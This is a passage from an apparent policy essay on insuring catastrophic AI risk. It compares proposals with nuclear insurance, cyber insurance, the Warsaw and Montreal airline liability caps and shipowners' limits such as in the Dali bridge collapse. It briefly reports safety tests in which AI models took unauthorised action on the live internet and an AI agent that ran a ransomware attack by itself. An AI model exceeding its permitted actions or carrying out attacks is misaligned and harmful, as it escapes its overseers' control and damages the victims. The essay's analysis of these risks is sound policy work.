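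In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Sharkey and Abraham say they think these worries are exaggerated. They point out that silent cover already extends to AI liability, and they expect dedicated AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a $16.5 billion business in the United States. They are probably right about everyday claims, such as those over a chatbot's bad advice to customers. But cyber insurance took about twenty years to grow, and most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe.

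### Why insurers avoid AI catastrophes

Insurers have a standard list of nine tests for whether a risk is insurable. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI in 2025 and found that it failed three outright. According to CSIS, two of these are the size of the largest possible loss and how little the insurer knows about what its customers are doing. CSIS is inconsistent about the third, calling it the frequency of losses in one passage and the average size of a loss in another. AI does badly on both, because nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe and the losses on record range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

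Insurers may be able to cover AI without a record of past losses, since they had no record of reactor accidents when they first covered nuclear power. Trout argues that AI is easier to learn about, because testers can attack a working AI system cheaply and cannot do the same to a working reactor. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests. An insurer could conclude from this that models sometimes escape, but could not estimate how often an escape would cost $300 billion. It would also need new test results for each new model.

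AI risk is also hard to insure because one fault can cause many losses at once. If 10,000 houses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a year, their insurer can expect about ten fires and set its premiums to cover them. If 10,000 businesses rely on the same AI model, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that harms them all, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and 10,000 claims in a year when the fault occurs. The average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer needs enough capital to pay 10,000, and customers must pay for that capital every year. Channelling would limit insurers' exposure by putting the risk into a single policy, but it would not reduce the damage from a fault.

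Deliberate misuse makes prediction even harder. Attackers change their methods when defences improve, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. AI is also making attacks cheaper. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig documented a ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out by itself after a person had chosen the target. Insurers had assumed that small companies were not worth attacking because sophisticated attacks needed a paid team. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that attackers now exploit a newly disclosed software flaw within about ten hours, down from more than two years in 2018.

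CSIS proposes four remedies:

- a national database of AI incidents, with anonymous voluntary reports and compulsory reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure
- a joint review of AI exclusions by state and federal officials, and a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI
- a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, introduced in stages
- licensed private verifiers, which would check companies' AI systems against agreed standards so that insurers don't have to rely on what customers tell them

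The database is the cheapest and probably the most useful. CSIS would model its voluntary part on an American aviation scheme that gives pilots some protection from punishment when they report near misses. Near misses are the best information an insurer could get about catastrophes that have not happened yet.

It is more doubtful that the verifiers would work. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, paid for the CSIS paper. Weil has objected that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public licence and that their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. But a strict verifier could still lose clients. Connecticut will test the idea from July 2027, when it can license up to five verifiers.

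### Money from rivals, investors and the state

Most of the money for a $200 billion cap would have to come from outside the insurance market. One possibility is an industry pool like the one for American reactors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests about $500 million of private cover for each developer, then a pool in the low tens of billions, with the federal government covering losses above that. The nuclear pool draws on 95 reactors, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models. If five developers split the whole $200 billion equally, each would owe $40 billion. A catastrophe might also frighten customers away from AI, reducing the value of every company in the pool just as the payments came due.

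Friedman's shared residual liability would make more money available to victims, because it sets no limit on what rivals owe. If the worm's developer could pay only $50 billion, the other frontier companies would owe the remaining $250 billion. Companies the size of Alphabet and Microsoft might be able to pay this, but start-ups could not, so the richest companies would become guarantors for the whole industry. They would have good reason to oppose new competitors, since each one would add to what they might owe. Victims would also have to collect from companies that had done nothing wrong and would probably fight the claim, unless the law made those companies set money aside in advance.

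A catastrophe bond does set money aside in advance, using investors' funds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how one could work for AI. Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of protection for three years. It sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which sells $1 billion of bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. The developer pays the investors an annual coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If no event meets the bond's definition of a catastrophe, the investors get their $1 billion back after three years. If one does, the company pays out some or all of the money, and the investors lose that amount. Alphabet has already used such bonds for earthquake insurance.

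An AI catastrophe is much harder to define than an earthquake. A bond can pay out automatically only if both sides agree in advance on a number that an outsider can check, such as a wind speed. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* explains that scores on AI tests are unsuitable because they vary with the test, the evaluator and the version of the model. A bond could instead pay when losses exceed a set amount, but people would then argue about how much damage there was and whether AI had caused it. Bonds are also unlikely to make developers more careful, because if hundreds of investors each own a small share of the risk, none has much reason to inspect the laboratory.

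For a loss as large as the worm's, the only other source of money is the state. Governments have stepped in before when insurers withdrew. Britain set up a terrorism insurance pool in 1993 after IRA bombings in London. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it. The premium for O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold relative to the sum insured. In 2002, the United States agreed to share terrorism losses with insurers.

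An AI backstop would also need to define clearly which losses it covers. The drug company Merck spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack that cost it about $1.4 billion. CSIS wants the law to state in advance which kinds of model failure count, how large the losses must be, and which official decides.

Pricing also matters for safety. The United States pays for some oil spill damage from a fund financed by a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful companies pay the same rate as careless ones. Trout expects such funds to create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and thinks they make sense only alongside strict regulation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* likewise describes the American terrorism insurance scheme as a subsidy in practice. Trout's proposed fee on training runs would avoid this problem if officials could estimate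 each developer's risk.

### What cyber insurance did for security

Even a well-funded insurance market might not make AI developers safer. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers will not price AI liability to reward safety, and that governments should therefore regulate developers directly. Daniel Schwarcz is an insurance law professor at the University of Minnesota, not the Duke professor who replied to LoPucki, and Josephine Wolff studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University.

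Their evidence comes from cyber insurance, which the American government once hoped would improve computer security. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market. The theory was that insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked and charge less to customers who used them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. Because insurers renew policies every year, they could also update their requirements much faster than Congress could pass a law.

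The cyber insurance market grew, but the theory's other predictions failed. Most insurers assess customers by questionnaire. A company can truthfully answer that it requires a second proof of identity at login and still have old accounts that need only a password. Because the answers reveal so little, most insurers set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry. A hospital that spends millions on security may therefore pay about the same as one with similar revenue that spends almost nothing. Insurers can stay solvent with such premiums, but customers learn that better security will not save them money on insurance.

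Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that competition has kept cyber insurers' assessments shallow, because brokers and customers press for quick, undemanding checks and an insurer that insists on more risks losing business. Insurers also learned less from claims than they might have, partly because their own lawyers sometimes kept the findings of investigations out of the record. They still lack good evidence about which safeguards prevent the most attacks. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

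Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder for insurers than cybersecurity. If a criminal uses an AI model to write malware, the victim and its insurer may never find out, in which case the loss won't appear in data on AI harms. Experts agree even less about how to make a model safe than about how to secure a network. Few insurers employ people who could examine a frontier model, and a fault in one popular model could affect customers in every industry. Schwarcz and Wolff do expect insurers to cope with some AI risks, such as those from self-driving cars, because crashes are frequent and hard to hide.

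Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require AI companies to report harms, test their systems and submit to audits. The United States did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, two decades after California's first law on data breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff blame the delay on the belief that insurers would gather the information themselves.

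Regulators would struggle with many of the same questions as insurers, because nobody in government knows exactly which safeguards a frontier developer needs either. But a regulator can demand information from every developer at once, and it has no customers to lose by being strict. These advantages are a strong argument for regulation wherever insurers compete for business and can exclude the worst losses.

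### When insurers do reduce harm

Trout agrees that insurance often fails to reduce harm. In his 2025 paper, he tries to work out when the benefits of an insurer's inspections, conditions and prices outweigh the harm from moral hazard. This is more likely when customers were taking too little care to begin with and the insurer has good reason to work hard at preventing losses.

Insurers can oversee policyholders more closely when they have a few large policies than when they have many small ones. An insurer can't afford to send engineers to 50,000 small businesses, but it could send them to five developers that each had a $2 billion policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

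Insurers also have to study rare, huge risks before selling a policy, because the first claim could ruin them. With small, frequent accidents, they can guess at a price and adjust it as claims arrive. Trout cites studies of pollution insurance that fit this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent pollution did little good and sometimes increased it, whereas insurance against disasters such as oil spills seems to have reduced them.

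Trout also prefers a single specialised insurer, because a monopoly keeps the benefit of the safety research it funds. In a competitive market, rivals may copy the results and undercut the insurer that paid for them. Mutuals have the best record, because their customers share whatever the insurer saves by preventing accidents.

Two parts of the nuclear bargain, strict liability and channelling, would encourage insurers to make developers safer. Courts usually judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so under a negligence rule a monopoly insurer could reduce claims by keeping the whole industry's standards low. Strict liability removes that incentive. Insurers can also be sued for bad safety advice, which discourages some from giving any. Channelling makes only the developer liable, so the insurer can inspect and advise without that fear.

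### Nuclear, cyber, terrorism and pandemic insurance

Nuclear power is Trout's best example. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects every plant it covers, and charges more if an inspection goes badly. Its ratings tend to agree with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with the industry's private safety index.

Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the risk better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, whereas a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual events that found the insurers' figure more accurate.

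The later record is less clear. Large American plants have now run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years. The insurers' rate implies about ten badly damaged cores over that time, and the government's rate implies 0.2. There has been one, at Three Mile Island. Reactors have become safer since the 1970s, so the insurers may well have been right at the time, but they may also have charged extra because they were uncertain.

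The insurers' effect on safety is harder to judge. Trout says serious incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%, "in no small part thanks to insurers". But the NRC licensed and inspected the same plants throughout, and nobody has separated the two effects. The insurers' share of the risk is also small. After inflation, the largest policy they offer is worth little more than it was in 1957.

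Trout reads the history of cyber insurance more favourably than Schwarcz and Wolff do. In 2017, when two global cyberattacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they collected. Payouts rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and later fell back. Trout attributes the rise mainly to the pandemic and the sudden move to working from home, but these cannot explain the part of the ransomware surge that came in 2019. Healthy profits are also consistent with Schwarcz and Wolff's view, because they accept that crude prices can keep insurers solvent.

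The profits also depended on others bearing the largest losses. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a worldwide outage that cost tens of billions of dollars. Insurers expected to pay between $400 million and $1.5 billion of that.

Trout has better evidence that insurers' methods have improved recently. Some insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form, and most have agreed on a few safeguards that every customer must have. This shows that insurers can learn to monitor a fast-changing technology, although Trout gives no figures for how many attacks these methods have prevented.

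Some insurers overlooked the risks of terrorism and pandemics. Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Some that thought they had excluded pandemics lost in court. Trout concludes that insurers can usually price a danger they have identified, even with little data, but that one they have missed can ruin them. He therefore recommends that AI insurers regularly work through possible disasters.

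### Trout's proposed mandate

Trout recommends that legislatures require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, and only against specific catastrophes, with coverage of about $2 billion or more each. Policies could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The insurer would need a high credit rating and could not be a captive (a subsidiary of the developer it insures), because a captive would have no reason to look after the rest of the industry.

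He contrasts this with a mandate that would require thousands of businesses to each carry about $100 million of insurance against all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would compete for customers, set rough prices and wait for claims, much as they did in cyber insurance. The largest developers would probably use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

No insurer is likely to offer $2 billion of cover voluntarily. Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual. If they did not, he would have the government compel insurers to create a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that the ordinary market rejects. He expects the pool to cost developers more than a mutual would and to spend less on prevention.

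Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from such a mandate, although he did this research before he joined and without its funding. He relies on studies by other scholars, which makes his argument easier to check, but he based the size of the mandate and the prices he expects partly on private conversations with insurers.

A $2 billion policy would do far more to get developers inspected than to compensate victims. Its payout would be 1% of the $200 billion cap Trout suggested in 2024, and would cover less than a cent of each dollar the worm's victims lost. The small sum also limits what the insurer would demand. If an $800 million precaution halved a 1% chance of catastrophe, it would save an insurer with $2 billion at stake only $10 million on average. The insurer would insist on cheap measures, such as better monitoring of tests, but would have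 little financial reason to insist on the $800 million precaution.

A mutual could have more at stake if its members also had to pay each other's excess losses, as Friedman proposes. Five developers that might each owe $40 billion for a rival's accident would want their mutual to inspect that rival closely.

### Which conditions AI meets now

Frontier AI meets some of the conditions Trout looks for. A few large companies build the most capable models, the worst accidents would be rare and enormous, and insurers know that such accidents are possible. Most of the other conditions are missing. No mutual or specialised pool exists, and American developers mainly face negligence claims under unsettled law. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captive insurers, which they would own themselves.

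Inspectors would also have a harder job than at a nuclear plant. A reactor changes little from year to year, but a developer may replace its best model within months. Developers also keep some of their strongest models from the public, and Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that this left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A mutual could require access to these models, and Trout suggests that developers lend it engineers, as nuclear companies have done for each other. But AI developers would be much more reluctant to show an unreleased model to a rival's employee, because they compete for the same customers, whereas American electricity companies mostly served separate regions when they began sharing staff.

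A legislature could create several of the missing conditions by making developers strictly liable, banning captives and forcing insurers into a pool. But it could not tell the pool's inspectors which safeguards would stop a very capable model from causing a catastrophe. The inspectors would have to learn that from tests and incident reports, which developers have little reason to share unless the law requires it. Trout also supports such reporting laws, and the regulation that Schwarcz and Wolff want would make his insurer more effective. The insurer would not make that regulation more effective, because a regulator can collect reports and order tests whether or not anyone is willing to insure the developer.

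## How the limits on airline liability to passengers were fought and abandoned

Insurers and investors can rely on a cap only if they expect it to last. Airlines had a cap on their liability to international passengers from 1933, when the Warsaw Convention took effect, until the late 1990s, when most of them gave it up. During those years, the limit led the American government to threaten to leave the treaty, and American claimants kept finding ways round it.

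### The Warsaw bargain

Governments negotiated the Warsaw Convention at conferences in Paris in 1925 and Warsaw in 1929. They wanted uniform rules for tickets and claims, and to help a young industry raise capital by limiting what an airline could owe passengers after a crash. The airline was liable for a passenger's injuries unless it proved that it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the accident, so the passenger did not have to prove carelessness. In return, the airline owed each passenger at most 125,000 gold francs, or about $8,300, unless the passenger proved wilful misconduct.

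The United States joined the Warsaw Convention in 1934. Secretary of State Cordell Hull told the Senate at the time that he expected the limit to give airlines a firmer basis for obtaining insurance, and thought passengers would gain from lower fares and fewer lawsuits (quoted by federal judge Robinson in *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of Sept. 1, 1983*, 1985).

The drafters stated the limit in gold, which might have protected it from inflation. But the business law professor Moore explains in *The New Montreal Liability Convention, Major Changes in International Air Law* that the limit in dollars barely moved, because the United States first froze the official price of gold and then left the gold standard. American consumer prices doubled between 1934 and 1955. Wages rose faster than prices, which mattered because damages for a death largely replace the family's lost income.

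### The Hague Protocol and the American ultimatum

In 1955 governments agreed in The Hague to double the limit to about $16,600. For Americans, this only restored the value it had in 1934. President Eisenhower sent the Hague Protocol to the Senate in 1959, with a plan to make American airlines buy up to $50,000 of accident insurance for each international passenger. The insurance bill failed, and the Senate returned the protocol in 1967 without approving it, according to the State Department's history in *Senate Treaty Document 107-14* (2002). The United States joined in 2003 for the protocol's cargo rules. By then most airlines had given up the passenger limit.

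On 15 November 1965 the American government gave six months' notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention. Its only stated reason was the low limits, and it offered to stay if airlines raised them to at least $75,000 and preferably $100,000. The airlines serving the United States agreed to $75,000. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American aviation, approved their agreement on 13 May 1966, two days before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The United States was the convention's most important member, and its threat to leave achieved far more than the Hague conference had.

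The airlines also gave up the defence that they had taken all necessary measures, so a family could collect up to $75,000 even if the airline was not at fault. Moore thinks the agreement was probably illegal, because the convention forbade contracts that changed its rules in advance. That is doubtful for the higher limit, since the convention expressly let an airline and a passenger agree to one.

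The new limit covered only journeys that started, ended or stopped in the United States. In *The Continuing Attacks by American Courts on the Warsaw Convention*, Welner worked out what the same passenger's family could recover on different routes a few years later.

| Journey | Most the family could recover without proving wilful misconduct |
|---|---|
| New York to Chile, which had not joined the convention | No limit |
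| New York to Argentina | $75,000 |
| London to Paris | $16,582 |
| Between two countries that had joined only the 1929 treaty | $8,291 |

### Defective tickets

Under the Warsaw Convention, an airline lost the limit on its liability if it accepted a passenger without delivering a ticket. American judges stretched this rule to cover tickets that nobody could reasonably have read. They reasoned that a passenger who knew about the limit could have bought flight insurance or decided not to fly.

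The leading case was *Lisi v. Alitalia*, which arose from the 1960 crash in Ireland of a flight from Rome to New York. The passengers had at least three days to read their tickets before departure, but the trial judge found that Alitalia had camouflaged the notice of the limit in "Lilliputian print". An appeals court agreed in 1966. The Supreme Court split equally in 1968, which left the ruling in place and allowed the families to seek full damages eight years after the crash.

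The 1966 agreement required airlines to print the notice in 10-point type, and some courts then removed the limit whenever the type was smaller. Korean Air Lines had used 8-point type on the tickets for Flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983. Robinson ruled that the airline kept its limit because the agreement set no penalty for small print. The Supreme Court reached the same result in *Chan v. Korean Air Lines* in 1989, so claimants could no longer use small type to avoid the limit. Moore explains in *Domicile and the Death of the Warsaw System; The Revenge of Komlos* that the Court held that judges could not add a penalty that the treaty did not contain.

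Meanwhile, a trial judge in Chicago had ruled in 1968 that the limit violated the constitutional rights of the family of Frank Burdell, who died when a Canadian Pacific flight from Hong Kong crashed at Tokyo in 1966. The judge's reason was that the limit restricted the family to about $8,300, when their undisputed financial losses were much larger. The airline appealed and then settled for $215,000, about 26 times the limit. The settlement left the constitutional question undecided, but it shows how much the threat of such a ruling could increase a family's compensation.

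### Wilful misconduct

Under the treaty, claimants could also recover more than the limit by proving wilful misconduct. Korean Air Lines Flight 007 was flying from New York to Seoul when it strayed more than 300 nautical miles off course into Soviet airspace. All 269 people on board died. In 1989 a jury found the airline guilty of wilful misconduct and awarded damages to 137 plaintiffs, according to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The appeals court struck out the $50 million in punitive damages.

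Hans Ephraimson, whose daughter Alice died on the flight, described the litigation in a statement printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 108-8* (2003). The families waited six years for the trial, and the airline then spent about six more on appeals, including three appearances before the Supreme Court. It then invoked a 1920 law that restricts what families can recover for deaths on the high seas. The litigation lasted almost seventeen years. The families had overcome the liability limit, but the delay and the 1920 law took away much of the benefit.

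The families of those killed when a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988 faced the same $75,000 limit. Their lawyers argued that Pan Am had disregarded federal rules on inspecting baggage, especially bags whose owners were not on the flight. A jury found wilful misconduct in July 1992, as the Second Circuit's *In re Air Disaster at Lockerbie Scotland on Dec. 21, 1988* records. The appeals court upheld that finding in 1994 but ordered the trial court to recalculate the damages.

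Moore thinks the appeals court greatly expanded the idea of wilful misconduct to reach this result. If he is right, an airline could not tell in advance which mistakes would make it lose the liability limit. AI developers would face the same uncertainty under a breakable cap.

### Suing the manufacturer

The Warsaw Convention limited what airlines owed, but it did not channel claims to them, so victims could sue the aircraft's maker for full damages. After a Turkish Airlines DC-10 crashed near Paris in 1974, killing 346 people, families sued its maker, McDonnell Douglas, in California over a cargo door that had opened in flight. The company and the other defendants eventually settled most of the claims.

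Suing the manufacturer required a defect in the aircraft, or at least a plausible claim of one. It would have been little use to the families of those killed on Flight 007, whose crew had flown off course. Where lawyers could claim a defect, the cap on the airline's liability gave them a strong reason to sue the manufacturer, even if the airline was more to blame. This is probably why manufacturers later joined the campaign for a treaty without limits on liability to passengers. A cap that protected AI developers but did not channel claims to them would likewise encourage victims to sue cloud hosts and deployers instead.

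### The airlines give up the limit

Moore reports that almost all American litigation over international air accidents after 1966 involved an attempt to get around the limits. Diplomats offered higher limits, including an unbreakable one of $100,000 in the Guatemala City Protocol of 1971, but two attempts to win Senate approval for a later version failed. The airlines' American trade association said in a statement in the Senate committee's report that the airlines acted on their own once it was clear that the Senate would not accept that version.

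In 1996 airlines agreed to completely waive the Warsaw limits for death and injury. They negotiated the agreement through their global trade body, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), with encouragement from the U.S. Department of Transportation. By June 2000, 122 airlines with more than 90% of the world's air transport business had signed, according to *Senate Treaty Document 106-45* (U.S. Senate, 2000). Most of them also promised to pay each victim's proven losses up to 100,000 SDR, then about $135,000, regardless of fault. Families suing these airlines no longer had to prove wilful misconduct to recover their full losses.

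The Montreal Convention of 1999 turned the airlines' promises into law. For death and injury, the airline is strictly liable up to a threshold. Above it, the airline owes the rest of the proven loss, without limit, unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The threshold began at 100,000 SDR and has been 151,880 SDR since 28 December 2024, according to *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that looks after the treaty. The new threshold was worth about $202,500 at the October 2024 exchange rate.

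If a passenger's death costs her family $2 million, the airline must therefore pay about $202,500 whatever caused the crash. It must also pay the other $1.8 million unless it proves one of those two defences. An airline that had carried out every required check before a bombing might prove one, and the family would have to seek the rest from someone else.

ICAO reviews the threshold every five years to account for inflation. A revision takes effect automatically, even for states that do nothing, unless a majority of member states object (IATA, 2024). This is a large improvement on the Hague Protocol, which bound only the states that ratified it.

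The convention also gives most families the right to sue in the passenger's home country. Ephraimson described the case of Jessica King, a Californian working in Copenhagen, who died when her flight home from Milan collided with a business jet. Disputes in four countries over which courts should hear her family's claim delayed it. The nuclear treaties instead send every victim to one court so that it can divide a limited fund. Airlines have no fixed fund to divide, so each family can sue nearer home without reducing what the others receive.

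Airlines kept some protections in return. The Montreal Convention bars punitive damages, which Weil would use to charge AI developers for near misses. It also keeps limits on liability for delay, baggage and cargo. By October 2024, 140 states had joined the convention, according to ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024).

### Why the cap fell

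Inflation eroded the liability limit because the treaty had no procedure for raising it. By 1988, American prices were almost nine times as high as in 1934, so the $75,000 limit set by the 1966 agreement was worth about as much as the original $8,300 had been.

But linking the limit to prices would not have saved it, because American damages had grown much faster than prices. In December 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Archaic’ Treaty Will Limit Flight 103 Liability, Lawyers Say* reported that airlines had paid families an average of more than $500,000 after recent crashes within the United States. The family of one business executive had won $7.9 million. If the $75,000 limit had risen with prices from 1966, it would by then have reached about $274,000, little more than half the average payment.

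American objections hardened too. In 1965 the government was willing to accept a limit of $75,000. When the Senate considered a higher limit in 1981, the main obstacle was reluctance to accept any limit at all. Robinson also wrote in 1985 that the problem was "the very idea of any limit". An AI cap that rose with inflation, or even with wages, could meet similar opposition once people had seen a few victims go unpaid.

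Differences between countries explain why the Americans fought the limits hardest. Moore points out that American tort law had no comparable limit on damages for injury or death, and that governments elsewhere were more willing to accept one. The Hague Protocol eventually had 137 member states, according to the American Society of International Law. No single limit could suit both countries where courts awarded families millions of dollars and countries where they awarded a few thousand.

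The Montreal Convention deals with this by leaving the size of damages to national law. Moore objects that a family in the Central African Republic might receive far less than an American family for the same injury, which defeats the purpose of a uniform treaty. The old system was hardly uniform either, since Welner's passenger was valued at nine times as much on a flight to Argentina as on some other routes. A worldwide cap on what AI developers owed each victim would face the same difficulty. With a cap on the total for one accident, governments would not have to choose a figure for each person, but they would still argue over how to divide the money.

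Organised families contributed less to the end of the cap than their prominence suggests. *Lisi* and the American ultimatum came long before the relatives of those killed on Flight 007 formed groups in the United States, Japan and Korea. When those relatives first testified to the Senate in 1989, they supported a treaty that would have kept a limit. They became more influential in the 1990s, when they joined airlines, manufacturers, insurers, lawyers and officials in a working group that the White House convened. By then, the airlines no longer opposed them on the main point.

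Insurance was probably the main reason the airlines changed sides. American airlines already faced unlimited liability for domestic crashes, and insurers covered it. Removing the limit on international flights therefore increased a kind of risk that insurers already covered. The limit also saved airlines less than it seemed to, because an airline could spend years defending it in court and still have to pay full damages.

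But cheap insurance cannot be the whole explanation. Insurers cancelled airlines' war-risk liability cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it was still scarce and expensive almost two years later, according to Canadian Underwriter (2003). American airlines nevertheless urged the Senate to ratify the Montreal Convention in the summer of 2003. They had already operated without the limit for several years, and they wanted the same rules to bind their foreign competitors.

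The cap was therefore of limited use to airlines, even though it lasted so long. After *Lisi*, an airline could not be sure that its limit would hold in an American court. Yet a family still had to accept the limit, however outdated, unless it could show that the ticket was defective, prove wilful misconduct or sue a manufacturer. An AI cap could fail in the same way, remaining in force long enough to leave victims' losses above it unpaid while giving insurers little certainty.

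### Passengers and the victims of AI

Airlines could give up their cap because they knew roughly how many people one crash could kill or injure. Flight 103 carried 243 passengers. Pan Am would have owed their families about $18 million at $75,000 each, or about $122 million at $500,000 each. An insurer can cover even the larger sum. Even 500 passengers at $5 million each would cost $2.5 billion, a quarter of Weil's estimate for the largest liability policies. By contrast, the $300 billion computer worm had three million victims. The airlines' success in insuring unlimited liability to passengers is therefore weak evidence that AI developers could do the same.

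Passengers also have a contract with the airline. They choose to fly, they may pay less because of the limit, and they can buy their own insurance. American judges thought this so important that they refused to enforce the limit when passengers had no fair chance to learn of it. A company that pays to use an AI model is in a similar position, and its contract could include a limit on damages. The hospitals and factories that the worm shut down had no such contract. Judges who disliked a cap could not object to how a contract disclosed it, but they would also have less reason to think that the victims had accepted it.

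The political pressure might also be different. A crash leaves a passenger list, which helps bereaved families find one another and hire lawyers together. Many victims of an AI system might never learn that it caused their losses. The worm's victims could be a powerful group if investigators identified the model quickly, but victims of scattered frauds would find it much harder to organise against a cap.

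People on the ground hit by a falling aircraft are more like the worm's victims than passengers are, because they have no contract with the airline. The bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 also killed eleven residents of Lockerbie. The Warsaw limit did not apply to claims for their deaths, and the United States never ratified the separate 1952 treaty on damage to people on the ground.

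## How claimants got round shipowners' limits, and how the limits rose

Shipowners had limits on their liability centuries before airlines did, and unlike airlines they have kept them. The limits also bind strangers, such as the owner of a bridge that a ship hits, who resemble the worm's victims more closely than air passengers do. Shipping is therefore a good test of whether governments can raise a cap without losing it, and whether a law can confine claims to the operator.

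### From the ship's value to its tonnage

Early limits depended on what the ship was worth. In some countries an owner could settle every claim by handing over the ship, or whatever was left of it. In the United States, the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851 still caps what an owner owes at the ship's value after the accident plus its earnings from the voyage, so a worse accident can produce a lower cap. After the Titanic sank in 1912, claims reached about $22 million, but the fund to pay them was only a fraction of that (Martinez Gutierrez 2026, *50th Anniversary of the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims*).

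Most other shipping countries calculate the limit from the ship's tonnage. A 1957 treaty did so, but an owner lost the limit if the accident involved its own "actual fault or privity", and courts disagreed about what that meant. In 1976 governments raised the limits, in some cases by 250% to 300%, according to *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC)* by the IMO, the United Nations' shipping agency. In return, claimants could break the limit only by proving that the owner personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly and knew that the loss would probably result.

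Marine insurance does not cover an owner's wilful misconduct, and Martinez Gutierrez explains that under the 1976 test an owner should lose its limit only where it would also lose its insurance. An owner that keeps its cap therefore has insurance to pay up to it. Courts in several countries nevertheless broke the limit in less extreme cases. In 2021 the IMO's member states adopted resolutions stating that gross negligence is not enough to break the limit and that the crew's conduct is irrelevant. The resolutions carry weight but do not bind judges.

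The 1976 treaty also dealt with claimants who sued someone other than the owner to avoid the limit. It extended the limit to salvors, insurers and anyone whose mistakes the owner is responsible for, but not to shipbuilders. This differs from channelling because victims may still sue anyone the limit covers, though they cannot collect more by doing so.

Governments have raised the limits twice since then. A 1996 protocol increased them and made later increases easier. In 2009, an oil spill from the Pacific Adventurer cost far more to clean up than the owner had to pay. Australia then asked for higher limits, and they rose by 51% in 2015. By May 2026, the protocol had 66 member states with about 70% of the world's shipping tonnage.

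However, states could join the protocol without leaving the 1976 treaty, and some states belong only to the older one. In December 2019 a ship cut the power cable between Sicily and Malta and blacked out Malta. The evidence pointed to a tanker from Singapore. Singapore applied the 1976 limits, while Malta applied the much higher new ones. An owner in that position has a strong reason to set up its fund in the country with the lower limits before anyone sues. A treaty that raised an AI cap would need to make its members leave the earlier treaty.

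### The Dali

On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The collapse killed six construction workers and closed the port. The ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their total liability to about $43.7 million. They started with a value of up to $90 million for the ship, subtracted $47.5 million for repairs and salvage, and added about $1.2 million of earnings. According to the ABA Journal, rebuilding the bridge could cost between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion, which is at least 98 times the limit they sought.

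The modern treaty, which the United States has not joined, would hardly have helped. The Dali measures about 95,000 tons, and the current limit for property claims rises in steps:

1.51 million + (28,000 × 604) + (40,000 × 453) + (25,000 × 302) = about 44 million SDR

The treaty's limit would have been just under $60 million when the bridge fell. Maryland would have gained about $15 million but faced a much harder test for breaking the limit. The treaty's limits have risen twice since 1976 and are still tiny compared with the damage one large ship can do.

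No court has decided whether the 1851 limit applies to the Dali. In January 2026, Judge James Bredar let Synergy keep relying on the Act, although Maryland and the workers' families argued that a manager did not count as an owner (Insurance Journal, 2026). The companies then settled with Maryland for $2.25 billion, about 51 times the limit they had claimed. They had already agreed to pay the federal government $102 million (Fortune, 2024). They settled with the last of the families days before the trial, which Bredar postponed indefinitely on 1 June (AP, 2026).

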